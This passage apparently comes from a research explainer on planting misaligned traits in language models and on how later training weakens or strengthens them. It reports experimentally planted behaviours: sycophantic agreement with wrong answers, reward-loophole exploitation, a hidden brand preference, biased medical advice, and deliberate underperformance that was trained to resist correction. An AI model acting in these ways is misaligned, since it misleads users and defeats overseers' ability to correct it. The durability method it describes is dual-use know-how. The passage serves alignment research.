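The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and chat examples from the start, with 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. That is more than fifty times the rate when the chat examples came after the insecure code, although the two experiments weren't a matched comparison. Yet the mixed model also looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions. The order of training made a similar difference to the philosophy of impermanence.

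### Later training that strengthens a trait

Later training doesn't always weaken what researchers have planted. Africa and Mani used *consistency training*, which encourages a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples. The labels usually come from the model itself, so an unwanted behavior can end up in the training data.

The effect of consistency training depended on the habit. It reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and the exploitation of scoring loopholes in 63%, but it reduced agreement with users' wrong answers in only 25%. In the Llama base models, which had no instruction training before the habit was planted, it raised such agreement by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the instruction-trained versions, the average change was close to zero.

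Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviours and strengthens coherent ones. Exploiting loopholes is brittle because a model does it in many different ways, while agreeing with users is coherent because a model follows much the same template of praise each time. A preference for one brand would probably be coherent too, since it leads to the same recommendation every time. The effect also seems to depend on selecting or revising the answers. When the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection or revision, agreement with wrong answers hardly changed.

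A simplified calculation suggests how dose could matter here. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends Halden with probability p and a rival otherwise. Developers sample two answers to each request and train only on pairs that agree. The share of Halden recommendations in the new training data is then

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

Training weakens the preference if p is 0.4, which makes the share 0.31, but strengthens it if p is 0.6, which makes the share 0.69. A slightly larger dose of instillation could therefore cause corrective training to reinforce the preference. No known experiment has tested this, and Africa and Mani found that selecting among answers explained little of the effect on brittle behaviours.

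None of these fixed behaviours can show whether a model that understood its training would protect its goal by training-gaming.

### Damage from planting

Model organisms may be fragile because of how researchers make them. One team tested published model organisms in 2026 and found that most expressed much less consistent preferences than the models they came from. They also followed instructions less well, even when their exam scores had held up. One group trained on synthetic documents mentioned fictional names from those documents in 15% of 18,584 replies, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. Other researchers thought "damaged" was too strong a word for some of these effects. A developer of some of the tested models pointed out that they had been trained in a format without reasoning, which probably explained their broken reasoning traces.

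Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that the training method used to plant a rule affects how much the model's chat quality and reasoning suffer. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained through SFT to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The SFT versions kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The DPO versions did significantly better on both.

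Generic training can repair a model damaged by the planting, and the repair may also remove the planted behaviour, as may have happened with the philosophy of impermanence. A gentler recipe might have left less to repair, so the weights might have moved back less. Researchers could test this by planting the same goal in two models, one with a gentle recipe and one with a damaging recipe, until it appeared equally often in both, then applying the same correction to each.

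A more natural model won't necessarily be more durable, though. Wang and colleagues also reduced damage by averaging the planted model with the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

The researchers tried this on a model trained to recommend more aggressive medical treatment for young patients. With q = 0.8, the merged model lost a fifth of the planted weight change but still gave the biased answer about as often as the model with the planted bias. Later training would have less of the planted change to undo, but they didn't test how well the bias survived it.

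Researchers can also design training to make a planted behaviour last. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), models trained to underperform on purpose stopped doing so when researchers fine-tuned them on any data, even if it was unrelated. The researchers then added a stage that simulates corrective training and teaches the model to keep underperforming despite it. The resulting model resisted correction better, on average, than any other model organism they compared, so the behaviour is not inherently fragile. However, the simulated corrections closely resembled the ones in the test, so the model may be less resistant to other kinds of training.
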